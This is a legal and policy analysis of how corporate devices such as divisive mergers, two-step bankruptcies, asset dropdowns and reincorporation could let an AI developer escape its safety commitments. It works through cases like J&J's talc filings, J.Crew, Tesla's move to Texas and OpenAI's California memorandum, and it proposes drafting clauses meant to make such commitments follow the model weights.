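A bankruptcy filing normally freezes lawsuits against the filing company and gathers the claims in one court. J&J wanted that result for the talc claims without putting its profitable business into bankruptcy.

LTL had no operating business, but it did have a funding agreement with J&J worth $61.5 billion. J&J had a good reason to provide the agreement, because claimants left with an empty company could have attacked the split as a *fraudulent transfer*, meaning a transfer that wrongly puts assets out of creditors' reach. But the agreement also gave LTL access to so much money that a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, dismissed its bankruptcy case on January 30, 2023, because the company was not in financial distress. Reorg (2023) reported that the court called the agreement "not unlike an ATM disguised as a contract".

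The court rejected the bankruptcy but did not undo the split. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the court gave full effect to the divisive merger when deciding which company owed what, and then looked only at LTL's own finances.

J&J's third attempt used Red River Talc, a Texas subsidiary created in 2024, and offered about $9 billion to settle roughly 90,000 claims, according to The Texas Lawbook. Judge Christopher Lopez dismissed that case on March 31, 2025. Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson's "Red River" Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025) gives two main reasons: there were irregularities in how claimants had voted on the plan, and the plan would have released companies outside the bankruptcy from claims by people who hadn't agreed to release them. The Supreme Court had ruled out such releases the year before, in a case about Purdue Pharma.

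Some claimants wanted the deal, and three groups asked Lopez to revive the case so that the parties could fix its flaws or go to mediation. J&J chose not to appeal. It said it would fight the claims in the ordinary courts and reverse about $7 billion of its reserves for them, according to MT Newswires' *Johnson & Johnson Faces Setback as Bankruptcy Court Denies Talc Settlement Plan* (2025).

### Bestwall is still in bankruptcy

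The same manoeuvre has worked much better for Georgia-Pacific, a building and paper products company. In 2017 it became the first company to try the two-step, when it moved its asbestos liabilities into a subsidiary called Bestwall and put Bestwall into bankruptcy. Bestwall filed in the region of a different appeals court, the Fourth Circuit. In August 2025 that court rejected asbestos claimants' attempt to end the case. On June 1, 2026, nearly nine years into the bankruptcy, the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit 'Two-Step' Bankruptcy* (2026).

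The claimants had asked the Supreme Court whether a company that admits it can pay its debts may use bankruptcy. Bestwall replied that the appeals court hadn't decided the issues they were raising. The Supreme Court declined the case, leaving the question open, and the appeals courts still disagree about whether a company must be in financial distress. In August 2026 the executor of a mesothelioma victim's estate was back before the Fourth Circuit, asking it to lift the freeze on her claim and arguing that Bestwall had filed in bad faith (Mealey's, *Executor In Georgia-Pacific Debtor's Case Tells 4th Circuit Stay Relief Warranted* (2026)).

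Delay matters even more for a safety commitment. Safeguard Y is a year away, so if a court took three years to overturn a restructuring, Lab A's group could still have sold the model without Y for the whole period that mattered.

### Delaware's rule on dividing companies

Delaware gave limited liability companies (LLCs) a similar power on August 1, 2018, and extended it to limited partnerships in 2019. Under section 18-217 of its LLC statute, an LLC can divide into two or more LLCs under a plan that allots its property, debts and duties. The rule doesn't cover corporations, so a developer organised as one would have to convert first or hold the assets in an LLC. That may not be much of an obstacle, since AI groups already use LLCs. OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks both name an LLC as a responsible company, though a reviewer would need to check whether each was formed in Delaware.

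Under the statute, a division doesn't count as an assignment or transfer. If a contract forbids Lab A to transfer the weights, Lab A could divide, allot the weights to a new LLC and argue that it had transferred nothing. The law firm Shearman & Sterling (2018) warned that companies could use the statute to avoid transfer restrictions. If an LLC in OpenAI's group divided, it could similarly be unclear whether the OpenAI Foundation's right to consent to sales of material assets applied.

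Delaware's legislators protected people who had signed contracts before LLCs could divide. If both the LLC and the contract date from before August 1, 2018, a restriction on mergers or asset transfers also restricts a division. Later contracts must restrict divisions expressly, as Skadden's *Delaware Enacts Amendments to LLC Act and Delaware General Corporation Law* (2018) advised. The exception for old contracts is very unlikely to help anyone enforce AI developers' safety frameworks, because these are recent. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in 2023.

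Creditors get more protection:

- A lender's security over an asset follows the asset to whichever company receives it.
- If the plan doesn't allot a debt, every resulting company owes it.
- If the division is a fraudulent transfer, all the resulting LLCs are liable, according to the law firm Kramer Levin.

The second protection could occasionally help with a safety promise. If Lab A's lawyers forgot to allot the promise to either company, someone could argue that it bound both, provided a court treated it as a liability. But competent lawyers would allot it to the company without the weights.

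### Kerr-McGee and the fraudulent-transfer test

The oil company Kerr-McGee had decades of pollution to clean up. It moved its oil and gas business into a new company, also called Kerr-McGee. The old company kept the chemical business and the environmental liabilities, was renamed Tronox, and became a separate company. Anadarko, another oil company, bought the new Kerr-McGee in 2006. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009, and the US government and Tronox's trustees sued to recover the assets.

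In December 2013 a bankruptcy judge found that Kerr-McGee had arranged all this to evade its debts, including the clean-up costs, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Anadarko settles legacy claims against Kerr-McGee for $5.15 billion*. The judge estimated that Anadarko owed up to $14.5 billion, Rappler reported. Anadarko settled in April 2014 for $5.15 billion, just over a third of that amount. More than $4.4 billion of the settlement went to environmental clean-up and claims. The settlement took effect in January 2015, more than five years after Tronox's bankruptcy.

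American law has two main tests for a fraudulent transfer. Under the first test, a transfer is fraudulent if the company meant to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. Courts usually have to infer this from the circumstances, such as a transfer to an insider shortly before a lawsuit. Under the second, a transfer is fraudulent regardless of intent if the company received much less than the assets were worth and, as a result, couldn't pay its debts or had too little capital for its business.

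Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets and owes $4 billion for a clean-up. It moves $8 billion of assets to a sister company for $1 billion. It now has $3 billion to pay a $4 billion debt, so its creditors can pursue the sister company. If it had owed only $1 billion, it could still have paid in full, and the transfer would have passed the second test however low the price was.

### How J.Crew moved its brand away from its lenders

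J.Crew, an American clothing retailer, had borrowed against assets that included its trademarks. The loan agreement limited what J.Crew could move to *unrestricted subsidiaries*, which the agreement didn't bind. It also contained exceptions, known as baskets, that allowed particular kinds of investment. J.Crew used three of them in sequence:

| Step | Why the agreement arguably allowed it |
|---|---|
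| J.Crew moved 72.04% of its trademarks, worth $250 million, to J.Crew Cayman, a subsidiary that the agreement bound but that hadn't guaranteed the loans | One basket allowed $150 million of investments in such subsidiaries, and a second covered the rest |
| J.Crew Cayman moved the trademarks to J.Crew Brand Holdings, an unrestricted subsidiary | A third basket allowed investments of any size if J.Crew Cayman financed them with the proceeds of an investment it had received |
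| Brand Holdings licensed the trademarks back to J.Crew | The lenders no longer had security over them |

J.Crew seems to have arrived at the odd figure of 72.04% by working out how much of the brand it could transfer under the first two baskets. Brand Holdings could then borrow against the trademarks, and J.Crew used that ability to deal with its parent company's debt. Shop staff and customers would have noticed nothing, because J.Crew kept the exclusive right to use its name.

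The second step was the most doubtful. Torys' *The J.Crew "trap door" and its implications* (2019) points out that the trademarks may not have been "proceeds" of a financing, but that nobody litigated the point. When J.Crew heard that lenders might declare a default, it sued first for a ruling that the agreement allowed the transfer. Lenders with 88% of the secured loans then accepted a deal that deleted the third basket and included mutual releases. According to the law firm Aird & Berlis, the remaining 12% sued, arguing that the changes needed unanimous consent. Lenders have since written contract terms to block this kind of transfer.

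Someone reading the three baskets separately could easily have missed the problem, and a safety commitment can have the same weakness. Suppose Lab A promises to keep its weights within the group, except that it may license them to a foreign subsidiary to serve customers abroad. If another exception lets that subsidiary sublicense whatever it receives, the weights can go to anyone. A reviewer should try combining the exceptions in sequence, starting with any whose recipient has looser rules than Lab A. Reviewers should also be suspicious of limits set in dollar amounts, since Lab A would probably be the one to value its own weights.

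### Ben & Jerry's under two owners

Ben & Jerry's is the closest match to an AI mission lock, because its dispute is about a mission and a board. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and the company's independent directors, describes the terms of Unilever's 2000 purchase. The independent board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity, and it could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark. Unilever couldn't remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked in writing. Unilever's chief lawyer at the time said, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

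#### The sale of the Israeli business

The first big dispute was over the Israeli brand rights, which Unilever sold to the licensee's owner, Avi Zinger, after the directors tried to end sales in the occupied West Bank. Ben & Jerry's sued in July 2022, arguing that the sale broke the merger agreement (Fortune, 2022). Unilever had already announced that the deal was closed. In August a judge refused to block the sale because Ben & Jerry's hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm (Just Food).

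The two sides settled that December, but Zinger kept the brand rights. According to the foundation's brief, Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority, pay $5 million to organisations that the board's chair would choose, and pay $20 million to a group that supports Palestinian farmers.

#### The spin-off

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept 19.9% of the shares. A spin-off turns a subsidiary into a separate company, usually by giving its shares to the parent's shareholders. According to the brief, Magnum had told investors that the spin-off wouldn't change Ben & Jerry's governance. Both sides accept that Magnum took over Unilever's obligations.

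Within days, Magnum adopted new eligibility rules for directors, including a nine-year term limit that counted past service and a code of conduct they had to sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that by late January 2026 six of Ben & Jerry's eight board members had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever.

The directors argue that disqualifying someone amounts to removing them, and that the merger agreement sets no term limit. Magnum says that the directors became ineligible and that it acted within its contractual rights (ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026)). It also accuses the former chair, Anuradha Mittal, of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). Mittal has sued for defamation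 and says that the companies vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

The directors have the better argument on the text as the plaintiffs quote it. Under the agreement, the owner "shall not otherwise remove" a director, and a new rule that ends a sitting director's term has that effect. Magnum's best answer would be that owners normally set board qualifications and that the agreement didn't take that power away.

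#### What the court has decided

The directors had sued Unilever in November 2024, before the spin-off, alleging that it had censored the company's statements on Gaza. They later added claims that in 2025 Unilever blocked criticism of Donald Trump and ousted a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denies the censorship and says the executive resigned voluntarily. On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, as Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports. He held that the merger agreement didn't let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf.

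Two claims over missed payments survive, and the directors can still challenge the eligibility rules. No court has decided whether those rules broke the agreement. The foundation said in July that its operations were at risk without funding, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing it (Harvey 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum* (Neerman 2026) reports that Ben & Jerry's founders were still trying to separate the brand from Magnum in October.

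According to the directors' brief, Unilever argued before the spin-off that their worries about it were premature. After the spin-off, Unilever asked the court to replace it with Magnum as a defendant, and Castel agreed that Magnum should become the main defendant. Each request may have been legally sound, but together they meant that the directors couldn't test the spin-off in advance and faced a different opponent afterwards. Anyone relying on a similar promise should ask both the old and the new owner for written assurances before a spin-off closes, covering the directors' seats as well as the text of the promise.

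### Why creditor law mostly ignores safety promises

Nearly all the rules that undid or limited these transactions were written for creditors, meaning people a company owes money to. The US government had a claim against Tronox for clean-up costs, the talc claimants said J&J's product had already injured them, and J.Crew owed its lenders money. Lab A usually owes nothing to the members of the public who would be safer if it kept its promise. They might become creditors after an accident, but the promise is meant to prevent one.

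A few parties could qualify as creditors earlier. A state that had already won a penalty against Lab A would, and a customer with a contract claim might. But fraudulent-transfer law would only help them collect what Lab A owed them. If Lab A paid a $1 million penalty, the state would have no further claim as a creditor, even if Lab A had transferred the weights to a company that had made no safety commitments.

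Suppose Lab A, a Delaware LLC formed in 2023, divides in two. Lab A remains bound by its promise about threshold X and its agreement with the trust, and keeps $300 million in cash and $50 million of debts to suppliers. A new company, Lab D, gets the weights, the training code and the compute contracts, and hires the staff. Lab D then sells the model without safeguard Y.

Lab A can pay its suppliers six times over, so the division passes the solvency test. It would probably pass the intent test too, because Lab A's managers wanted to escape a promise, not to cheat the suppliers. The talc and Tronox splits separated the victims from the valuable assets, but here anyone the model injures can sue Lab D, which has the valuable business. That makes the division even harder to challenge under creditor law.

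| Existing rule | Would it catch Lab A's division? |
|---|---|
| The trust's consent to changing the sentence | No, because the sentence stays the same |
| A contractual ban on transferring the weights, if Lab A had signed one | Probably not, unless it covers divisions |
| Delaware's rule on debts that the plan doesn't allot | No, because the plan allots the promise to Lab A |
| Fraudulent-transfer law | No, unless Lab A can't pay its creditors or meant to cheat them |
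| The requirement to file for bankruptcy in good faith | No, because neither company files |
| SB 53 | Partly: Lab D could need its own framework once it trains a frontier model, but could choose weaker thresholds |
| Delaware courts' power to block a lawful step taken for an inequitable purpose | Possibly, if someone with the right to sue can prove the purpose |

The last rule gives the trust its best chance, but only if the trust learns about the division in time. The trust should therefore have a right to see any plan of division before it takes effect. The plan would show that the promise was going to one company and the weights to another.

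## Checking whether a move to another jurisdiction changes the obligations

The trust's best chance of stopping Lab A's division was to ask a Delaware court to block it. Lab A could weaken that option by ceasing to be a Delaware company before it divides.

When people talk about a company "leaving" a state, they may mean any of four moves, and each affects different obligations:

| What moves | Obligations that can change | Obligations that usually stay |
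|---|---|---|
| State of incorporation | Directors' duties, shareholders' rights to sue, rules for changing the charter | Contracts, product laws, liability for past conduct |
| Headquarters | Local tax and employment law | Directors' duties and product laws, plus a state's charity powers if the nonprofit still does business or holds assets there |
| Place of training | Local rules on testing and internal use | Laws tied to sales; export controls may restrict the move itself |
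| Place of sale | Product rules in the market that the company leaves | Directors' duties, and rules in the places where the company trains |

A reviewer should work out which of the four a commitment depends on. A promise in Lab A's charter is most exposed to Lab A reincorporating elsewhere, which it can do without moving any employees. Lab A's promise to comply with SB 53 depends more on where it trains and sells its models.

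### Moving from Delaware to Nevada or Texas

A Delaware corporation can become a Nevada or Texas one through a *conversion*, in which the same company continues under another state's law. The board proposes the conversion, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve it. Dropping PBC status takes the same majority by default, so a founder who needs only the board's agreement to drop it can usually move the company the same way. The company gets a new charter in the move, and the trust's consent right could disappear unless it covers conversions.

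Nevada law makes directors harder to sue. Directors and officers there owe damages for a breach of duty only if it involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law, unless the company's articles say otherwise. Delaware lets a company waive damages for its directors' carelessness but not for their disloyalty. Nevada also doesn't require directors to get the best price when they sell the company, and it lets them consider the interests of people other than shareholders. These rules might therefore appeal both to a board that wanted to put safety before profit and to one that wanted to neglect safety without being sued for it.

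#### When Delaware's courts defer to the board

The Delaware Supreme Court decided how closely judges should examine such a move in *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025). Gregory Maffei controlled the travel company Tripadvisor through its parent, Liberty TripAdvisor. In 2023 both boards approved converting the companies into Nevada corporations, and their papers listed better protection from lawsuits as an advantage. Both conversions passed because of Maffei's votes. Assuming his side cast all its votes in favour, only 5.4% of Tripadvisor's minority shareholders and 30.4% of Liberty TripAdvisor's supported the plan.

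Shareholders sued and asked for *entire fairness* review, in which the defendants must prove that both the process and the price were fair. The lower court let the case proceed on that basis. The Supreme Court reversed and applied the *business judgment rule*, under which a court presumes that directors acted properly and generally leaves their decision alone. It considered protection from lawsuits that nobody had yet threatened too speculative to count as a special benefit to Maffei and the directors.

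The court called this a "clear day" because the shareholders hadn't alleged that the companies were moving to avoid an existing or threatened lawsuit, or to prepare for a particular deal. Its reasoning leaves room for closer review when shareholders do allege one of these. In a footnote, the court added that a different standard could apply if directors took material steps towards a harmful transaction before the move, even if they completed it afterwards.

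Suppose Lab A converts to a Nevada company in March and moves its weights to Lab D in June. If the managers drafted the June plan in February, the trust could argue that March was not a clear day, but it would need to find the draft. Law360's *Del. Justices Back Trade Desk In Nevada Records Fight* reports that The Trade Desk, an advertising company, did not have to give a shareholder its directors' emails about moving to Nevada. A plan recorded only in emails may therefore stay hidden until it is too late to challenge the conversion.

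#### Tesla's new rules for shareholders

Tesla's move to Texas shows that shareholders' rights can change again after they approve a move. Holders of 63% of Tesla's outstanding shares voted for the conversion in June 2024. Excluding the shares of Elon Musk and his brother, support was 84%, according to the SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Reincorporation Tracker*. The board had assured shareholders that their rights in the two states were "substantially equivalent", according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Amend the Bylaws To Repeal 3% Derivative Suit Ownership Threshold*.

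Eleven months later, Texas changed its law on *derivative suits*, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. A Texas company can now set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of its shares, for anyone bringing such a suit. Tesla set its minimum at 3% the day after the law took effect. A stake that size was worth about $34 billion, 97.9 WEVE reported, whereas the shareholder who sued in Delaware over Musk's $56 billion pay package had owned nine shares.

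Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the ownership threshold for derivative suits, according to the statute's text in the SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Derivative standing*. A proposal to repeal the threshold at Tesla failed to win a majority at the company's annual meeting (Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws*). In March 2026 a federal court enforced the Texas law for the first time, dismissing a suit against the directors of Southwest Airlines (Berman Tabacco's *Texas Court Enforces New Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Suits*, 2026).

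A threshold like this could prevent Lab A's trust from bringing a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, unless large investors join. The trust's one special share may let it appoint directors, but it is a tiny fraction of the outstanding shares. The trust could still sue over its own rights, because the threshold applies only to derivative suits.

#### The lawsuits over xAI

Just before Tesla moved, shareholders filed three derivative suits in Delaware. Two accused Musk of breaching his duties to Tesla by founding a rival AI company, xAI, and hiring Tesla staff for it. One also alleged that he diverted Tesla's microchips to xAI and used Tesla's data to develop xAI's products. The alleged conduct resembles a transfer of Lab A's staff and technology to a sister company, but no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

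Tesla shareholders filed three derivative suits in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the last only hours before the vote to leave Delaware. Along with the move, shareholders approved a bylaw sending derivative suits to Texas. The court applied that bylaw to the suits and dismissed them, even though they had complied with Tesla's rules when filed (*In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, 2026).

Delaware's statute says that a conversion doesn't affect obligations or liabilities from before the move. But the Court of Chancery held that this determines which law governs the old conduct, not which court hears the case (Foley & Lardner, *Delaware Chancery Rejects "Race to the Courthouse"*, 2026). The facts favoured Tesla because it had announced the bylaw before anyone sued. In May 2026, the shareholders asked Delaware's Supreme Court to revive the cases (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Investors Look to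 Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk*, 2026).

Anyone relying on a Delaware court to enforce a safety commitment should put the choice of court in a contract that the company can't amend alone, because a vote to amend the bylaws can change a choice made only there.

xAI never had to leave Delaware, because it started in Nevada. Other companies are still moving, and in June 2026 Dell's shareholders approved a conversion from Delaware to Texas (Law360's *Dell Shareholders Approve Legal Move To Texas*). Dell makes computers, though, and none of these moves shows a frontier developer changing states to escape a safety commitment.

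### OpenAI's promise to stay in California

In September 2025, while California's attorney general was reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said executives had discussed leaving the state as a "last-ditch" option (SFist's *OpenAI Rumored to Be Considering Move Out of California*, 2025). About $19 billion in funding depended on the restructuring. OpenAI replied that it had "no plans to leave", which doesn't rule out that executives discussed it (Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat*, 2025).

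Moving OpenAI's headquarters out of California would not by itself have ended the state's review, because California's powers over charities don't depend on where a charity has its head office. OpenAI would also have had to move its business and assets out of the state, and Delaware's review would have continued anyway.

The next month's settlement included a commitment that OpenAI would "remain right here in California", according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The memorandum says OpenAI will keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California, but makes this subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and both boards' duties under Delaware law. If the directors decided that the mission required a move to Texas, they could argue that the memorandum allowed it.

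The nonprofit must also give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. The notice must contain all the material facts. The attorney general can treat an incomplete notice as never filed, so the 21 days wouldn't start until OpenAI supplied the missing facts.

Notice makes a secret move a breach in itself and gives the state time to respond but, as with the other decisions that require notice, no veto. This clause also has three gaps:

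- "Headquarters" has no definition. OpenAI could keep a head office in San Francisco and move most of its researchers and all of its training elsewhere.
- The clause doesn't mention reincorporation. A conversion to a Nevada company would require notice only if it also changed the mission, control of the company or the nonprofit's special shares.
- The duty applies before the nonprofit *consents* to a move, but relocation isn't on the memorandum's list of decisions that need its consent. The company could argue that it can move by itself, leaving the nonprofit nothing to consent to.

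The attorney general could respond that the last argument would make the relocation clause pointless for the company's headquarters. That is a good response, but "before either headquarters moves" would have been safer wording than "before consenting".

The memorandum also sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both sides accept that court's authority, so OpenAI would still have to answer there after a move. This provision is stronger than Tesla's old bylaw because OpenAI can't end the memorandum on its own.

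### Laws that follow the product

A developer can change its headquarters or state of incorporation and still face laws that apply because of what it trains or sells. Three such laws matter most for frontier developers.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it trains, not by where its offices are. The Act doesn't specify how far it applies outside California. A court would probably look for some connection with the state, such as customers, staff or computers there. If Lab A moved to Austin but kept selling to Californians, it would have a weak argument that the Act no longer applied to it.

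New York's RAISE Act is more explicit. It covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company based outside the EU must generally appoint a representative inside it, which gives regulators someone to contact.

For Lab A, the likely results are as follows:

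| Lab A's move | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes a Nevada corporation | Still applies | Still applies | Still applies |
| Moves its headquarters to Texas but sells everywhere | Probably still applies | Still applies | Still applies |
| Trains abroad but sells everywhere | Probably still applies | Still applies | Still applies |
| Stops offering the model in that market | Unclear if Lab A still trains or has staff in California | Applies if Lab A still develops or runs the model in New York | Mostly stops applying to that model |

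#### Withholding the model

A developer can avoid most of the EU's rules for a model by not offering it there. This costs the developer revenue, and it protects Europeans from some harms, such as a chatbot that manipulates its users. It protects them much less from the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover. If Lab A sells a model without safeguard Y in Asia and someone uses it to make a biological weapon, the resulting outbreak could still reach Europe.

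The law also has limited reach over models that a developer withholds from the market and uses only internally. The EU AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could run a powerful model internally for months before most of the Act's duties apply. California's SB 53 covers some risks from internal use, but the state would have trouble applying it to a company that does all its work elsewhere.

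#### Training through a foreign affiliate

Suppose Lab A's parent sets up Lab E abroad. Lab E trains the next model and licenses it to Lab B, which sells it in California. Lab B has no duties under SB 53 because it hasn't trained a model. Lab E is a frontier developer, but to enforce the law against it, California would have to show that its courts have jurisdiction over a company with no offices in the state, and then collect any penalty abroad.

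Lab A itself would find this harder. It has already trained a frontier model, so it remains a frontier developer and would have to report on a new frontier model it deployed, even one trained by Lab E. The exit works best when the seller has never trained a frontier model.

The EU closes most of this gap by defining a provider to include a company that *has a model developed* and markets it under its own name. Lab B could be the provider if it sold Lab E's model in Europe as its own. California could do something similar by putting SB 53's duties on whoever first offers a frontier model in the state, as well as on whoever trained it.

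### Manus and the limits of relocation

Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, is the best recent test of whether a developer can escape a government's authority by moving. Its founders built it in China and moved it to Singapore in June 2025, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*. They also cut its Chinese workforce and turned to overseas customers. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion.

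China's Ministry of Commerce began assessing the deal in January 2026. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees economic planning, announced a decision prohibiting the purchase and ordering the companies to reverse it (Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026).

Meta complied with China's order even though its acquisition of Manus had already closed. By June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). In August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete data some users had generated since the acquisition (China Daily, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026).

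The order was one sentence long, so outsiders have to infer the reasons. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks regulators looked at the substance of the business rather than its legal address. Engineers had developed much of the technology in China, and the founders and data still had close ties to the country. The legal move was also incomplete, since two affiliated companies in Beijing remained active, according to TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026).

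China was still able to cancel the acquisition of Manus after the company moved to Singapore. But the order did not reverse the move, and it doesn't show that China could control how Manus trains or releases its products there. China also used a national security power that gives it very broad discretion. Its rules treat an investor as having control if it can materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology, even with less than half the shares. California's attorney general has no comparable power when enforcing SB 53.

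The United States has similar powers over foreign deals. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review foreign purchases of American businesses, and since January 2025 a separate rule has restricted some American investment in Chinese AI. These powers might stop Lab A from selling itself to a foreign buyer. But they exist to protect national security, so officials could approve a sale to a buyer from a friendly country even if safeguard Y did not carry over.

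### Do companies really leave because of regulation?

Some companies change their state of incorporation because of the law. Liberty TripAdvisor's managers told its directors that a related group of companies had faced at least eight shareholder suits in Delaware since 2012, and recommended reincorporating in Nevada partly for its protection from liability. This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from board papers rather than a public threat to move. But a company that moves to avoid shareholder lawsuits won't necessarily move to avoid a safety law that would still apply afterwards.

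The wider figures are less clear. ArentFox Schiff's *The ‘DExit’ That Never Happened* reports that new incorporations in Delaware rose by 30% in 2025, and this rise suggests that founders still like the state. But the data leave out companies that left, and a few departures as large as Tesla's could matter more than thousands of small new companies.

Share prices don't show much about whether investors mind these moves either. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative calculates that Tesla's shares barely reacted to the announcement of its move, but the calculation uses January 16, 2024, three months before Tesla formally announced the plan.

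Threats to move a headquarters may well be mostly bargaining. OpenAI reportedly discussed leaving California when it needed the attorney general's agreement, and stayed after getting it. The memorandum addresses OpenAI's location first, and states that the company can now expand in California "as a result of this agreement". Both sides evidently treated its presence in the state as something to trade. The memorandum also credits California's talent with much of OpenAI's growth, and a company that left would risk losing researchers who didn't want to move.

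This doesn't prove that OpenAI was bluffing, since it might have left if the state had blocked the deal. The threat may also have won it better terms even if it never intended to go. Cost is probably the best guide to which threats to believe. Reincorporation mainly takes paperwork and a vote, so a reviewer should expect a company to do it if the benefits are large enough. Moving thousands of staff is far more expensive, and giving up California's customers as well would be harder still.

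If a lab threatens to leave unless a regulator relaxes a safeguard, the regulator should first work out which of its powers over the lab would end with the move. If the lab moved its head office and still sold to the same customers under the same product law, the state would lose jobs and tax revenue, but the safeguard would still apply.

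## Drafting clauses that make a commitment follow the work

A private promise binds only the people who made it, unlike a law that covers a product, which still applies after the company that makes the product moves. If Lab A's promise is to stay with the model, the drafter has to specify how. The drafter can bind affiliates, bind successors, tie the duty to the weights, require recipients to sign before they receive anything, and add a general rule against avoidance. Lenders, licensors, unions and tax authorities have tried versions of these clauses, and the ways those clauses failed help show what the wording needs.

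### Binding affiliates

The promise should cover Lab A, its parent and every company that either controls, and the parent has to sign it too. SB 53's definition of an affiliate would do as a starting point, but it depends on control, and lenders have learned how easily a borrower can get around a control test.

After J.Crew moved its trademarks out of its lenders' reach, lawyers wrote a term known as the *J.Crew blocker*. In its full form, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2025), it bars any unrestricted subsidiary from owning or exclusively licensing important assets at any time. Borrowers often negotiate a narrower version, such as one that covers only intellectual property or one that covers transfers but not ownership.

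Two later deals went round it:

- In 2024 Pluralsight, a software training company, moved intellectual property to a subsidiary that its loan agreement did restrict but that hadn't guaranteed the loans. As CreditSights explains, this was only the first of J.Crew's two steps. The blocker covers unrestricted subsidiaries, so it doesn't reach a subsidiary like this one. Lenders wrote a Pluralsight blocker.
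- In February 2026 Xerox (2026) announced a joint venture with the investment firm TPG, which raised $450 million. Xerox gave the venture its trademarks and took a licence to keep using them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Xerox and the Non-Subsidiary Drop-Down* (2026).

Proskauer's *The Latest Liability Management Technology* describes a deal that matches Xerox's, without naming the company, and explains why neither blocker would have helped. The borrower owned only a minority of the venture, so the venture wasn't a subsidiary of any kind, and most of the loan agreement's restrictions didn't apply to it.

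Lab A could do the same by putting its weights into a venture in which it holds 40%. Proskauer suggests that lenders ban transfers of important intellectual property either to anyone or to any entity in which the borrower keeps a stake. Lab A's promise needs the ban on transfers to anyone, because an unrelated buyer can release a dangerous model as easily as a part-owned venture can.

Copying a lender's clause word for word would also be a mistake. Lenders worry about *exclusive* licences, because those take the value of a brand away from the borrower, but Lab B needs only a non-exclusive licence to sell the model without safeguard Y.

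### How quickly lenders changed their contracts

Buccola and Nini (2024), in *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions*, measured how often new loans included protective terms. They read 664 secured loan agreements from January 2016 to June 2022, each for a loan of at least $50 million from several lenders. They compared the agreements signed before two well-known deals with those signed after.

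The first, by J.Crew, began in December 2016. The second, by the mattress company Serta Simmons, came in June 2020. Without moving any assets, Serta got a bare majority of its lenders to agree that new debt would rank ahead of the existing loans, and let only those lenders swap their old loans for the new debt. This is called an *uptier*, and it puts the other lenders behind them in the order of repayment.

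| Term in new loans | Before J.Crew | Between J.Crew and Serta | By mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unrestricted subsidiaries at all | About half | About half | About half |
| J.Crew blocker, among loans that allow unrestricted subsidiaries | None | About 6% | More than half |
| Any term that blocks an uptier | About 40% | About 40% | About 85% |

Lenders responded to Serta within a year but took more than three years to respond to J.Crew. Even then, they restricted only transfers of intellectual property and didn't reduce the total value that borrowers could move to unrestricted subsidiaries.

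Buccola and Nini think lenders tolerated these subsidiaries because they have honest uses, such as financing a new line of business separately. On their account, lenders changed their minds because of a burst of deals between April and July 2020, in which five well-known companies in trouble moved intellectual property, which is easy to undervalue. They accept that the market may simply have been slow to react. Either way, professional investors with a lot of money at stake waited for several more losses before they fixed a weakness everybody in their business had heard of, and people who draft a safety commitment may not get several chances to fix it.

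The largest borrowers were also the least restricted. Only 26% of the largest quarter of loans completely ruled out a J.Crew-style transfer, compared with 78% of the smallest quarter. Buccola and Nini suggest that large firms get more value from the flexibility. Bargaining power could also explain the difference, and a frontier developer has plenty of it.

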